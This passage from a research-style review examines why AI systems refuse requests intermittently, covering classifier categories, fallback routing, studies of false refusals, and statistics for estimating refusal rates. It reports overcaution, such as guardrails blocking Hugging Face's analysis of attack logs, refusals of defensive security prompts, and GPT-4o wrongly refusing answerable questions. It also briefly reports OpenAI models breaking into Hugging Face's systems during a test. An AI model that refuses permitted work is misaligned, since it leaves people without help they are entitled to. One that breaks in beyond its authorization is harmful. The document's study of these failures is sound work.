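
Anthropic charges for these refusals only in categories where it measures a low volume of false positives, so the volume is presumably higher for cybersecurity and general harms (see the last column). Anthropic doesn't give numbers, though, and a category with few requests would have few false positives whatever its error rate.

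The reasoning category can affect people who use a model to rate texts. Rating prompts often ask for the model's reasoning in a separate field next to the score, and Anthropic lists such fields among the common triggers. When such a field triggers a refusal, the cause is the evaluator's instructions, so any article sent with them could fail. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result.

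Some refusals come with no category. Anthropic describes this as a normal, permanent result for refusals that don't fit a named category, so waiting or asking again won't reveal a reason. A named category identifies only a policy area, so a "bio" label on a refused news article doesn't show which sentence raised the score.

A refusal can also arrive partway through a response. Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. Someone who keeps it might mistake half a summary for a short one. In a batch job, which processes many requests together, a refused request comes back marked as succeeded, so a script that only looks for errors will count it as an answer.

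Anthropic's pages give conflicting accounts of how the model's own refusals appear. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that classifier blocks and model refusals both produce the stop signal. A November copy of *Handle streaming refusals* says that only classifier blocks do, and that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation from September 2025 gave the same account as the November copy. The June page may contain an error, or the behaviour may have changed for a time.

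The later account is the better guide to current behaviour, but relying on either page alone would be risky. If the model's refusals arrive as text, a count of stop signals misses all of them. If the model's refusals and the classifier's both produce the signal, a refusal with no category could have come from either. Evaluators therefore need to read the ordinary responses, count the signals and record each signal's category.

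### Fallback and sticky routing

When a developer turns fallback on, by default Anthropic's system picks the substitute model based on the refusal category. Some categories, including reasoning extraction, have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands. Developers can also name up to three substitutes, which the system tries in order. The substitutes may have classifiers too, and the user gets a refusal if every model in the list declines.

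Fallback can make refusals intermittent. If the substitute model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit, the system returns the original refusal. A flagged article could be summarized at a quiet hour and refused at a busy one, even if its classifier score never changed.

The response a user receives also depends on whether the developer streams it, showing the text as the model writes it. If a classifier stops a streamed summary halfway, the substitute model continues from the partial text, so two models write one summary. Without streaming, the system discards the partial text and the substitute model starts from the beginning.

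After a fallback, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail, but it can ruin a repeated test.

Suppose the original model's classifiers would block an article 30% of the time, and an evaluator asks for a summary 20 times in one conversation with fallback on. On average, the first block comes on the third or fourth attempt. If sticky routing then works every time, the substitute model handles all the remaining attempts. The evaluator sees one block in 20 attempts and estimates a refusal rate of 5%, even though the substitute wrote most of the summaries.

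Starting a new conversation for each attempt may not prevent sticky routing. The system identifies a conversation by a fingerprint computed from its opening content, and limits the record to one organisation. Two separate tests from the same organisation that begin with exactly the same request might therefore match. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the opening has to match. Evaluators can avoid the problem by turning fallback off, since sticky routing applies only to requests with fallback on.

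Even without fallback, repeating a request in the same conversation can inflate the estimated refusal rate, because the refused content stays in the history and can trigger the classifier again. *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, before continuing.

It's also easy to miss that a substitute model answered. A response normally contains a marker where one model took over from another. When sticky routing sends a request straight to the substitute, the response has no marker, because no model declined the request. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists each attempt and whether a fallback model served it.

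### Detectors with different boundaries

Two classifiers for the same kind of harm can flag different texts. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on attempts to get around the safeguards. Their probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's caught more attacks than using either alone, because the two made different mistakes.

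In October 2026, Anthropic announced another detector, which it calls self-assessment. According to Business Today, Claude finishes its response and then writes a short judgement of whether the conversation involved potential harm. The judgement can include a reason, a category, a priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses it to select conversations for later review. It doesn't block anything, and users don't see it.

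On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This is what you would expect if the two detectors mostly agree on serious cases but use different thresholds for milder ones. The figures don't show which detector was right when they disagreed.

Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate of 1% for self-assessment. That would be high for a classifier that blocks requests, since the newer constitutional classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. A false positive in self-assessment affects users less because it only leads to a review. But if a developer replaced one blocking classifier with another that disagreed with it on 1% of requests, some articles would start to fail and others would start to work.

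Companies also differ in what they look for first. In a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier checks only whether the content relates to biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. An ordinary news report about a flu outbreak would probably reach OpenAI's second stage because of its subject, while Anthropic's probe might let it through. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily refuse it more often, because the second stage makes the final decision.

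A company can apply different safeguards to the same model. Anthropic sets them separately for each model and category, and makes them stricter where a model is more capable. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and that Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5.2 consistently refused a virology article that Mythos 5.2 summarised, the difference would almost certainly come from the safeguards.

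## Features of a text that have been linked to intermittent refusal

Researchers have linked refusals to an article's wording, its subject, the harm it describes and defects in its content. But most of them counted how many different prompts a model refuses, not how often it refuses the same one. Like a source's overall refusal rate, this count doesn't show whether a feature leads to more texts that are refused sometimes or just more that are always refused.

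### Paraphrases of the same request

Researchers can test whether wording affects refusal by rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* does this with ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. The researchers took 2,000 harmless prompts from three public benchmarks and produced five paraphrases of each. Some paraphrases swapped words or changed the level of formality, and others made the keywords sound milder or harsher. Each of nine models responded to every prompt once, at temperature 0. The two Llama 2 models refused about 60% of the prompts, and the other seven refused between 1.9% and 8.2%.

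The simplest result would be the share of paraphrase sets that drew both refusals and answers, but the paper doesn't give it. Instead, it compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{drift} + 0.1 \times \text{probability shift} + 0.5 \times \text{perplexity contrast}$$

Drift measures how much the tokens of the two prompts differ in meaning. The other two terms measure how differently the model predicts the two prompts, token by token and overall. If the average over the five comparisons reaches 0.75, the refusal counts as severely confused. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The paper concludes that Mistral's refusals contradict its other responses much more often.

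That conclusion is shaky. The score goes up when two prompts are less alike, so a high score could mean that the paraphrases were loose. The five comparison prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection. A set has only six prompts, including the original, so all five can come from the same set only if the model answered every other version. Because the score relies on each model's own representations and probabilities, 0.75 may also be easier to reach with one model than with another.

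ParaGuard has other weaknesses:

- The paraphrases don't have to be close. A paraphrase passes if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.60, and two sentences on one subject can reach that while asking for different things.
- The researchers kept only prompts with middling scores from automatic risk detectors (0.30 to 0.70). This makes disagreement easier to find, but the refusal rates don't carry over to ordinary text.
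- Keywords such as "sorry" and "can't" decided what counted as a refusal. An answer that used one of these words for another reason would be labelled a refusal, which matters most for models that rarely refuse.

Mistral 7B refused prompts with higher risk scores somewhat more often. Among paraphrases close to the original in meaning but not in wording, it refused 9.8% of 183 high-risk prompts and 6.4% of 171 low-risk ones. The difference, about 18 refusals against 11, could easily be chance.

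A text whose paraphrases are sometimes refused and sometimes answered is worth testing repeatedly, because small changes in wording have the largest effect near the boundary between refusing and answering. But ParaGuard has only one response per prompt, so it can't show whether any of its prompts are near that boundary.

### Copyright and other topics

Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts repeatedly, sorted them into 12 topics, and counted the unstable prompts, those with a stability index below 0.8.

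| Topic | Prompts | Unstable | Average stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% | 0.568 |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% | 0.862 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0% | 0.990 |

Larsen suggests that refusals are unstable where it is unclear whether a request is harmful, and that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm than on copyright. This fits the idea that unsettled rules leave cases near the boundary. But responses to copyright prompts could also vary because the model hasn't memorized the text it is asked to reproduce. It might then write a loose imitation or a short extract, which a judge could label a partial answer on one attempt and a full answer on the next. One copyright prompt drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so refusals accounted for little of its instability.

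The topic labels are also rough. The prompts came without usable ones, so Larsen assigned them by keyword, and 292 prompts matched none of the specific topics. The self-harm group has only 15 prompts. Even if 18% of all self-harm prompts were unstable, a sample of that size would contain no unstable ones about 5% of the time.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total the paper gives for any model is about 125 (14.3% of 876). Some prompts may have matched several topics, or the topic analysis may have combined models, in which case disagreement between models would look like instability within one. The gap between copyright and the other topics is large enough that it probably isn't all an artefact, but the 89% figure should be treated with caution.

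Asking for a summary of a copyrighted article also differs from asking for its text, so Larsen's result is more relevant to an evaluator who wants long verbatim quotations than to one who wants a rating.

### Biology with legitimate and dangerous uses

Some research is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can help people protect against harm or cause it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues, tested how models respond to legitimate dual-use requests in biology. It has 47 sets of three prompts. Within a set, the task stays the same while the biological target gets more dangerous. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus*.

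Nineteen models responded to each of the 141 prompts five times at temperature 0.7, and three other models labelled the responses. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the responses, and partial answers another 15.8%. Individual models refused from under 1% to about 95% of the time (the abstract and the results give slightly different limits). Refusals became more common as the target became more dangerous. xAI's Grok 4.20 distinguished most sharply between targets, with a refusal rate 79 percentage points higher for dual-use prompts than for benign ones.

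Matched prompts are better evidence than unrelated ones, but the versions in the published example differ in wording and software tools as well as in target. The dual-use version also calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The model could be reacting to those words rather than to the biology. Removing the labels while keeping the target would show which of the two it is reacting to.

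The odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for other companies' models. The margin of error is wide (6 to 78) when the analysis allows for there being only four Anthropic models. Almost all of their refusals had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals follow a few standard patterns and don't come from reasoning about each case. On a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse, all of the Anthropic refusals came from a content filter. If a filter also caused most of the refusals in the main test, many of those prompts may be refused on every attempt.

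Five trials per prompt are enough to find some boundary texts, but the headline rates are averages over prompts and don't identify any.

### Hateful text in a harmless task

A model can refuse a task meant to reduce harm because the text it has to work on is harmful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the abuse from hateful or offensive posts while keeping their meaning. The instruction was always the same, so differences in refusal rates between posts should come from the posts or from chance.

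The rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across models and three English datasets. Mixtral, an open model, refused 3.7% of one dataset and 32.5% of another. The dataset with more refusals contains many more names of social groups, which the researchers suggest as the reason. To compare groups, they calculated a ratio for each category *c*:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of category } c \text{ among refused posts}}{\text{share of category } c \text{ among all posts}}$$

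The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, against 0.81 for gender and sex. Models were roughly twice as likely to refuse a post about nationality as one about gender or sex. Refused posts were also more toxic than average, according to an automatic detector. The ratios don't control for toxicity, so models may have refused posts about nationality more often because those posts were harsher.

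Im and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the model rewrote the post but added moral advice, so these rates include some responses that an evaluator who needs only the rewritten text could use. Microsoft's Phi-4 model applied the labels, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to strong in a check of 200 responses.

Refusals are a practical problem for people who build datasets of rewritten posts. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) trained a separate classifier to find and remove the refusals. If models refuse the most toxic posts most often, removing refusals leaves a dataset with too few of those posts.

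### Attack material in security work

Security staff face a similar problem, because analysing an attack means handling the attacker's code. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to analyse the logs with frontier models from commercial providers. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

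Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face team had tried an unnamed model from a leading US company. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face blames the guardrails, but Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for Cisco's security research group Talos, that the model itself refused. If a classifier stopped the requests, sending the same logs again would probably have failed too. None of these accounts reports how many requests failed or whether any succeeded on a second attempt, so the case shows that attack material can get legitimate work blocked, but not that the blocks were intermittent.

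Bianco supports his argument with a larger study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. They refused 30.5% of the prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, or 12.2% overall.

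The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but it sorted existing prompts by keyword without matching them for meaning. A student who writes "payload" is probably also asking for something different than one who doesn't. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary. Keywords alone predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. A numerical summary of each prompt's full meaning scored 0.83, which suggests that the models were reacting to more than isolated words.

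Students who said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat such claims as a trick, because people trying to get around safeguards often make them. Models refused 50% of prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, but this figure seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

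The researchers also removed the claims of permission from refused prompts, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Intermittent refusal could produce the same drop even if the claims had no effect. If they sent only the refused prompts again, the rate could only stay the same or fall, and the model would have accepted some boundary texts the second time without any change. They would have needed to resend the original wording as well to measure how much of the drop came from removing the claims.

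The study also defines refusal broadly. It used text patterns to find refusals and counted generic advice that avoids useful detail as a refusal. Some of the effect may therefore reflect less helpful answers rather than outright refusals.

### The task, the answer format and the persona

*No for Some, Yes for Others* compared different tasks, 15 personas and nine prompt wordings on 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The prompts asked how a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability status would label a text. The study assigned personas and wordings at random, so differences in refusal rates between them are good evidence that the persona or wording affected refusal.

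When asked to judge how offensive a text was, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.27% with a persona and none without. Averaged over models and tasks, refusals were most common for a Black persona (14.67%) and a White one (12.34%), and least common for an able-bodied persona (4.24%). The model and the task affected refusals more than the persona did, and the newest Llama and Qwen models in the study hardly refused.

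The prompts also used three answer formats, which allowed an open answer, asked for only a label, or required the model to pick one of the options. The paper reports that models refused more when the answer was open. For offensiveness, the refusal rate with open answers was 39.65% for Gemma 2 9B and 51.98% for Qwen1.5 32B, each almost exactly three times the model's overall rate. If the three formats were equally common, as the design intended, nearly all of these models' refusals came from open prompts.

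The same calculation gives the opposite result for Llama 2, although the paper lists it as an example of the trend. Llama 2 7B refused 60.92% of open prompts but 76.54% of prompts overall, so it must have refused about 84% of prompts that restricted the answer format. Restricting the format may therefore reduce refusals in some models and increase them in others.

Part of the format effect could also come from how the study detected refusals. It counted any response that began with "No," as a refusal, but some prompts asked whether a certain kind of person would classify a text in a certain way. A model that was free to explain itself could have begun a real answer with "No," and been counted as refusing. The study also took only one response per prompt, at temperature 0, so it did not measure whether the false refusals were intermittent.

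Weidener and colleagues tested 36 prompts from their biology benchmark with four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Two evaluators could therefore get very different refusal rates for the same article and model if they use different system prompts.

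### Documents with missing or contradictory information

Defects in a document can also make a model decline, and declining may then be right. Muhamed and colleagues took 200 questions that leading models could answer from the accompanying material, then used language models to add defects of six types at three levels of severity. A careful reader could still answer at the lowest level, but at the two higher levels the model should refuse and give the correct reason. In one example, the question is when "the company" took control of India, and the altered passage mentions both the British and the Dutch East India companies.

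The table shows the share of responses that were refusals, whatever reason the model gave, averaged over the models tested. The models received a single passage in one version of the benchmark and several documents in the other.

| Material | Single passage | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Minor defect, still answerable | 34.3% | 45.9% |
| Ambiguity | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Contradiction | 87.7% | 55.8% |
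| Missing information | 88.5% | 43.1% |
| False premise in the question | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| Wrong level of detail | 94.3% | 47.2% |
| Question about opinion or prediction | 90.5% | 66.7% |

The models could answer the original questions, so the results are strong evidence that the defects caused refusals. On single passages, refusals also became more common as the defects got worse.

The 34.3% in the first row consists of mistaken refusals, most often on the grounds that information was missing when there was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, but missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused. Evaluators shouldn't assume from a model's refusal that an article lacks information.

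The rates are averages over models, so a figure near 50% doesn't show that ambiguous passages are boundary texts. The instructions also gave the models a list of refusal codes, which probably made them refuse more often than they would after an ordinary request for a summary. Language models created the defects, so the defects may be tidier than the confusion in a real document.

### Language and length

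Refusal rates vary widely by language, but it's hard to separate the effect of the language from that of the content. When Im and colleagues repeated their test in five other languages, Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different datasets, so the Chinese posts may have been milder or may have contained abuse that the model didn't recognise. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' court benchmark, Llama 3.3 refused translations into French far more often than translations into German, which is clearer evidence that the output language matters.

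In a more direct test, Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini remove the abuse, and translated the results back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Translation kept the subject of each post but could have weakened the insults before GPT-4o mini received them. The result shows that translating can reduce refusals, but not that the language itself was the reason.

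There is little evidence on length. Larsen found that prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable than single sentences (a correlation of −0.21 with his stability index). Im and colleagues found no consistent effect. On one of their datasets, GPT-4o mini tended to refuse shorter posts and Mixtral longer ones. Complex grammar made little difference either.

Both results come from short texts, so they are weak evidence about a ten-page report. Muhamed and colleagues found more mistaken refusals with several documents than with a single passage, but the questions in the two settings came from different sources. They also describe cases where an irrelevant document misled a model, such as a passage about a charging foul in sport that interfered with a question about credit charges. A longer text has more room for such distractions and for alarming words. To isolate the effect of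 length, someone would have to add neutral material to a fixed document and see whether the refusal rate changes.

### Why alarming words seem to have opposite effects

Larsen found that prompts with words such as "bomb", "hack" or "kill" got more consistent responses (a correlation of 0.18 with his stability index). This may be compatible with the evidence that alarming words cause false refusals of harmless requests. If such words make refusal more likely, they could cause a model to sometimes refuse a request it would otherwise answer, and to refuse more consistently a request it would already refuse most of the time.

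Suppose an alarming word adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal. The table shows the effect at temperature 1 on a harmful request that the model usually refuses and a harmless one that it usually answers. The last column is the chance that two attempts give different outcomes, 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Request | Log-odds | Refusal rate | Two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain wording | 1 | 73% | 39% |
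| Harmful, with alarming word | 3 | 95% | 9% |
| Harmless, plain wording | −3 | 5% | 9% |
| Harmless, with alarming word | −1 | 27% | 39% |

The word makes the model more likely to refuse both requests. It moves the harmful request further from the boundary between compliance and refusal, so the model refuses it more consistently. The harmless request moves closer to that boundary, and its outcome becomes less predictable. If the word had a much stronger effect, the outcome of the harmless request would become consistent again, because the model would nearly always refuse it.

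Larsen's data fit this account. The four models refused in 78.5% to 92.5% of their responses, so most of his prompts were ones the models usually refused. Within each model, prompts that drew more full answers also drew less consistent responses. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model refuses nearly everything, any full answer makes the responses to that prompt less consistent.

The correlation could also come from the topic. Requests for copyrighted text rarely need words like "bomb", and they were by far the least stable group. If they explain the result, removing them from the data should make the correlation mostly disappear. The correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in stability, and Larsen presents this part of his work as exploratory.

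A direct test would add the same words to harmful and harmless requests and run every version many times on one model. If the explanation is right, the model will refuse both kinds of request more often, but its decisions to refuse or comply will become more consistent for harmful requests and less consistent for harmless ones.

### Strength of the evidence

The last column of the table rates how strong the evidence is that a feature changes the average refusal rate. Larsen's results on copyright and length instead concern how consistent repeated responses are.

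| Feature | Evidence | Models tested | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*: some paraphrases fail and others succeed | Nine, including Llama 2, GPT-4o mini and o3 | Moderate that wording matters, weak on which changes matter |
| Alarming words | Campbell and colleagues: 30.5% refused with attack vocabulary, 11.2% without; Kim and Kim's training experiment | Three commercial or open models from 2024; four base models trained by the researchers | Moderate in the trained models, weak in deployed ones |
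| Copyright | Larsen: 89.3% of 112 prompts unstable | Small open models | Weak; topics assigned by keyword |
| Dual-use biology | Weidener and colleagues: more refusals for more dangerous targets | 19, including Claude, GPT and Grok models | Moderate; wording changed with the target |
| Hateful content and its target | Im and colleagues: posts about nationality and religion overrepresented among refusals | Nine, mostly open models | Weak; toxicity not held constant |
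| Claimed permission | Campbell and colleagues: 21.8% refused with a claim, 11.6% without | Three models from 2024 | Weak; no repeat with the original wording |
| Persona | *No for Some, Yes for Others*: large increases in some models | 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters | Strong for the affected models |
| Answer format | *No for Some, Yes for Others*: effects in opposite directions | The same 16 models | Moderate; the refusal labels may have favoured one format |
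| Defective documents | Muhamed and colleagues: refusals after deliberate changes to answerable material | More than 30 | Strong, when the instructions invite refusals |
| Language | Im and colleagues: 11.78% refused in English, 1.09% after translation into Chinese | GPT-4o mini | Moderate for translating, weak for language alone |
| Length | Larsen and Im and colleagues: small or inconsistent effects | Small open models, GPT-4o mini and others | Very weak; no long documents |

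## How to estimate a refusal rate and trace it to a feature

To test whether a name or phrase makes a system refuse an article, you first need to know how often it refuses the unedited article. One attempt can't show this, and ten give only a rough estimate.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose the system answers all ten requests about an article. If its true refusal rate is *r*, the chance of ten answers in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* reaches 26%. Ten answers therefore rule out rates above 26% (with one-sided 95% confidence), but the system could still refuse the article one time in five. After *n* answers and no refusals, the upper limit is

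$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. It takes 59 answers without a refusal to bring the limit below 5%.

Mixed results leave even more room. If the system refuses 5 of 10 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%. To estimate a rate to within *d* on either side, you need about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

attempts. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96 attempts. A margin of 5 points takes 384. Since *r*(1 − *r*) is largest at 50%, the texts that are hardest to predict also need the most attempts.

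Few studies run a single prompt nearly this many times. The biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues used five attempts per prompt. A model that never refused a prompt in five attempts could still have a true refusal rate as high as 45% on that prompt.

If you only want the average for a source, it's better to test many texts once than a few texts many times. With *K* randomly chosen texts and *n* attempts at each, the standard error of the average satisfies

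$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_i)}{K} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[r_i(1-r_i)\big]}{Kn}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the refusal rate of text *i*. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose a system always refuses 30% of a source's texts and never refuses the rest. Testing 200 texts once gives a standard error of about 3 points, while testing 20 texts ten times each gives about 10, although both take 200 requests.

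### Keeping the attempts comparable

These formulas assume that the attempts are independent and that the system stays the same. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because attempts within one conversation aren't independent, even if the system doesn't keep routing the conversation to a substitute model. Jordan found that all nine production models tested were less likely to answer a request, by 4 to 35 percentage points, after they had answered a harmless question on the same topic.

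A reasoning model can return an empty response without refusing, because it can reach its token limit before it writes anything the user can see. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text if he allowed it fewer than about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-5 mini needed about 2,000. He recorded nearly empty responses that had hit the limit as failed calls. An evaluator who sets a low limit to save money could mistake such responses for refusals.

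The provider can also change the system between attempts. Eight of the nine models Jordan tested had names that weren't tied to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats his tests will measure whatever the provider runs at that time. If you compare two versions of an article by alternating between them, instead of testing one this week and the other next week, any change in the system will affect both about equally.

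### How the judge's errors shift the rate

The refusal judge also makes mistakes. Write *q*<sub>R</sub> for the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and *q*<sub>A</sub> for the share of real answers that it labels as answers. The rate it reports will on average be

$$p = q_R\, r + (1-q_A)(1-r)$$

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared one such list with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged 4 of 106 answers as refusals. In a check of 50 responses, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that phrase matching caught only 36% of refusals. The phrase list in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) at first missed some responses because they used a curly apostrophe and the list had a straight one.

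With the error rates from the 200 responses (*q*<sub>R</sub> = 0.564 and *q*<sub>A</sub> = 0.962), a text that the system refuses half the time would have a measured refusal rate of about 30%. A text that it always refuses would measure about 56% and look like a boundary text. A text that it never refuses would have a 54% chance of receiving at least one "refusal" label in 20 attempts. These figures assume that errors are independent across responses. If a model always declines an article with the same unlisted sentence, the judge will miss every refusal and the measured rate will be zero.

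Language models are usually better judges than phrase matching. In the same comparison, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on 94% of responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 96.3% agreement for WildGuard, a classifier trained for this kind of labelling, and 90.0% for phrase matching. Model judges can err in the other direction. Jordan labelled 100 responses himself. His two judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and he disagreed with their shared judgment on 8 of those. In 7 of the 8, the judges had labelled the response a refusal or partial answer, while he had labelled it an answer.

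If you know the judge's error rates, you can solve the equation for *r*:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat p + q_A - 1}{q_R + q_A - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to adjust for imperfect medical tests. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but the same algebra works for refusals and turns the reported 30% back into 50%.

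The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If people have labelled *m*<sub>R</sub> refusals and *m*<sub>A</sub> answers to measure the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat r)^2\,\dfrac{q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A} + \hat r^2\,\dfrac{q_R(1-q_R)}{m_R}}{(q_R+q_A-1)^2}$$

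If a model refuses a text half the time, 100 attempts scored by a perfect judge give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With the phrase list as the judge and the 200 labelled responses, the margin is about 20. Most of the increase comes from the denominator, which is 0.28 for this judge and would be 1 for a perfect one.

A judge's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular text. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked the judge's labels in several Indian languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements. If you are studying one article, it's therefore worth reading a sample of the responses to it.

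Judge errors are a bigger problem when you compare two versions of a text, because the judge may miss more refusals of one version than of the other. Suppose a system refuses both versions half the time. The judge catches 95% of the refusals of the first version, which are blunt, but only 60% of the refusals of the second, which politely change the subject. If the judge never mistakes an answer for a refusal, the reported rates are 47.5% and 30%, so the edit seems to have reduced refusals by 17.5 points. Dividing both rates by the judge's average catch rate of 77.5% gives 61% and 39%, which widens the false gap to almost 23 points.

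In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that when a judge is used to compare two models' accuracy, assuming it has the same error rates on both can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. He found a case of this in real data on biology questions. His advice amounts to measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. For refusals, that means having people label responses to both versions of the text.

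### Where partial answers go

Even a careful judge needs a rule for responses that are neither clear refusals nor full answers, and researchers use incompatible rules. If a model does everything the user asked but adds a disclaimer, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the response a partial refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts it as compliance, but counts a response as a refusal if it stays on the topic of a harmful request and leaves out the usable details. It puts responses that only ask the user for missing material in a third category, "ambiguous".

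The definition of refusal can change the rate a lot. Weidener and colleagues report a refusal rate of 30.2% under their strict definition and 47.3% when they also count partial answers and non-responses. The models rank in almost the same order under both definitions, so the choice matters less for ranking models than for estimating how often one model fails.

Judges disagree most about partial answers. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. His counts imply a refusal rate of 87% using Llama's labels and 80% using Claude's. If partial answers count as refusals, the rates are 94% and 92%. This broader definition brings the rates closer together but hides whether a user got some of what they wanted. It is safest to report refusals and partial answers separately, then give the combined rate.

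For the same reason, anyone evaluating articles needs to decide in advance what counts as a usable answer. A complete summary may be usable despite an opening warning, but one that leaves out the central event is useless even if it contains no apology.

### Texts chosen because they failed

People usually start investigating a text after a system has refused it. This creates a selection problem that more careful labelling can't fix.

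Suppose a system refuses each of 1,000 texts in an archive 5% of the time, and each of the other 20 half the time. If an evaluator asks about every text once, the system refuses 60 requests on average, 50 about the first group and 10 about the second. Most of the refused texts are therefore ones that the system rarely refuses.

If the evaluator now tests the 60 flagged texts again, the expected refusal rate is

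$$\frac{50 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.5}{60} = 12.5\%$$

Refusals have dropped from 60 out of 60 to between 7 and 8 even though nothing has changed, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If the evaluator had reworded the texts between the two tests, the rewording would seem to have worked very well.

Keeping only the texts refused three times in a row loses most of the half-refused texts. About 95% of the remaining texts would be half-refused, but there would be only two or three of them, because the other 17 or 18 would have dropped out by chance. A better method is to ignore the first result and give each of the 60 texts 20 fresh attempts. An evaluator who keeps those with at least 5 refusals will almost always keep the 10 half-refused texts and reject the other 50. This takes 1,200 requests and still misses the 10 half-refused texts that the system happened to answer the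 first time.

To test whether an edit reduces refusals, the evaluator should rerun the original text alongside the edited version. The original's new refusal rate shows how much of the improvement would have happened without the edit. Campbell and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested removing claims of permission from refused security prompts.

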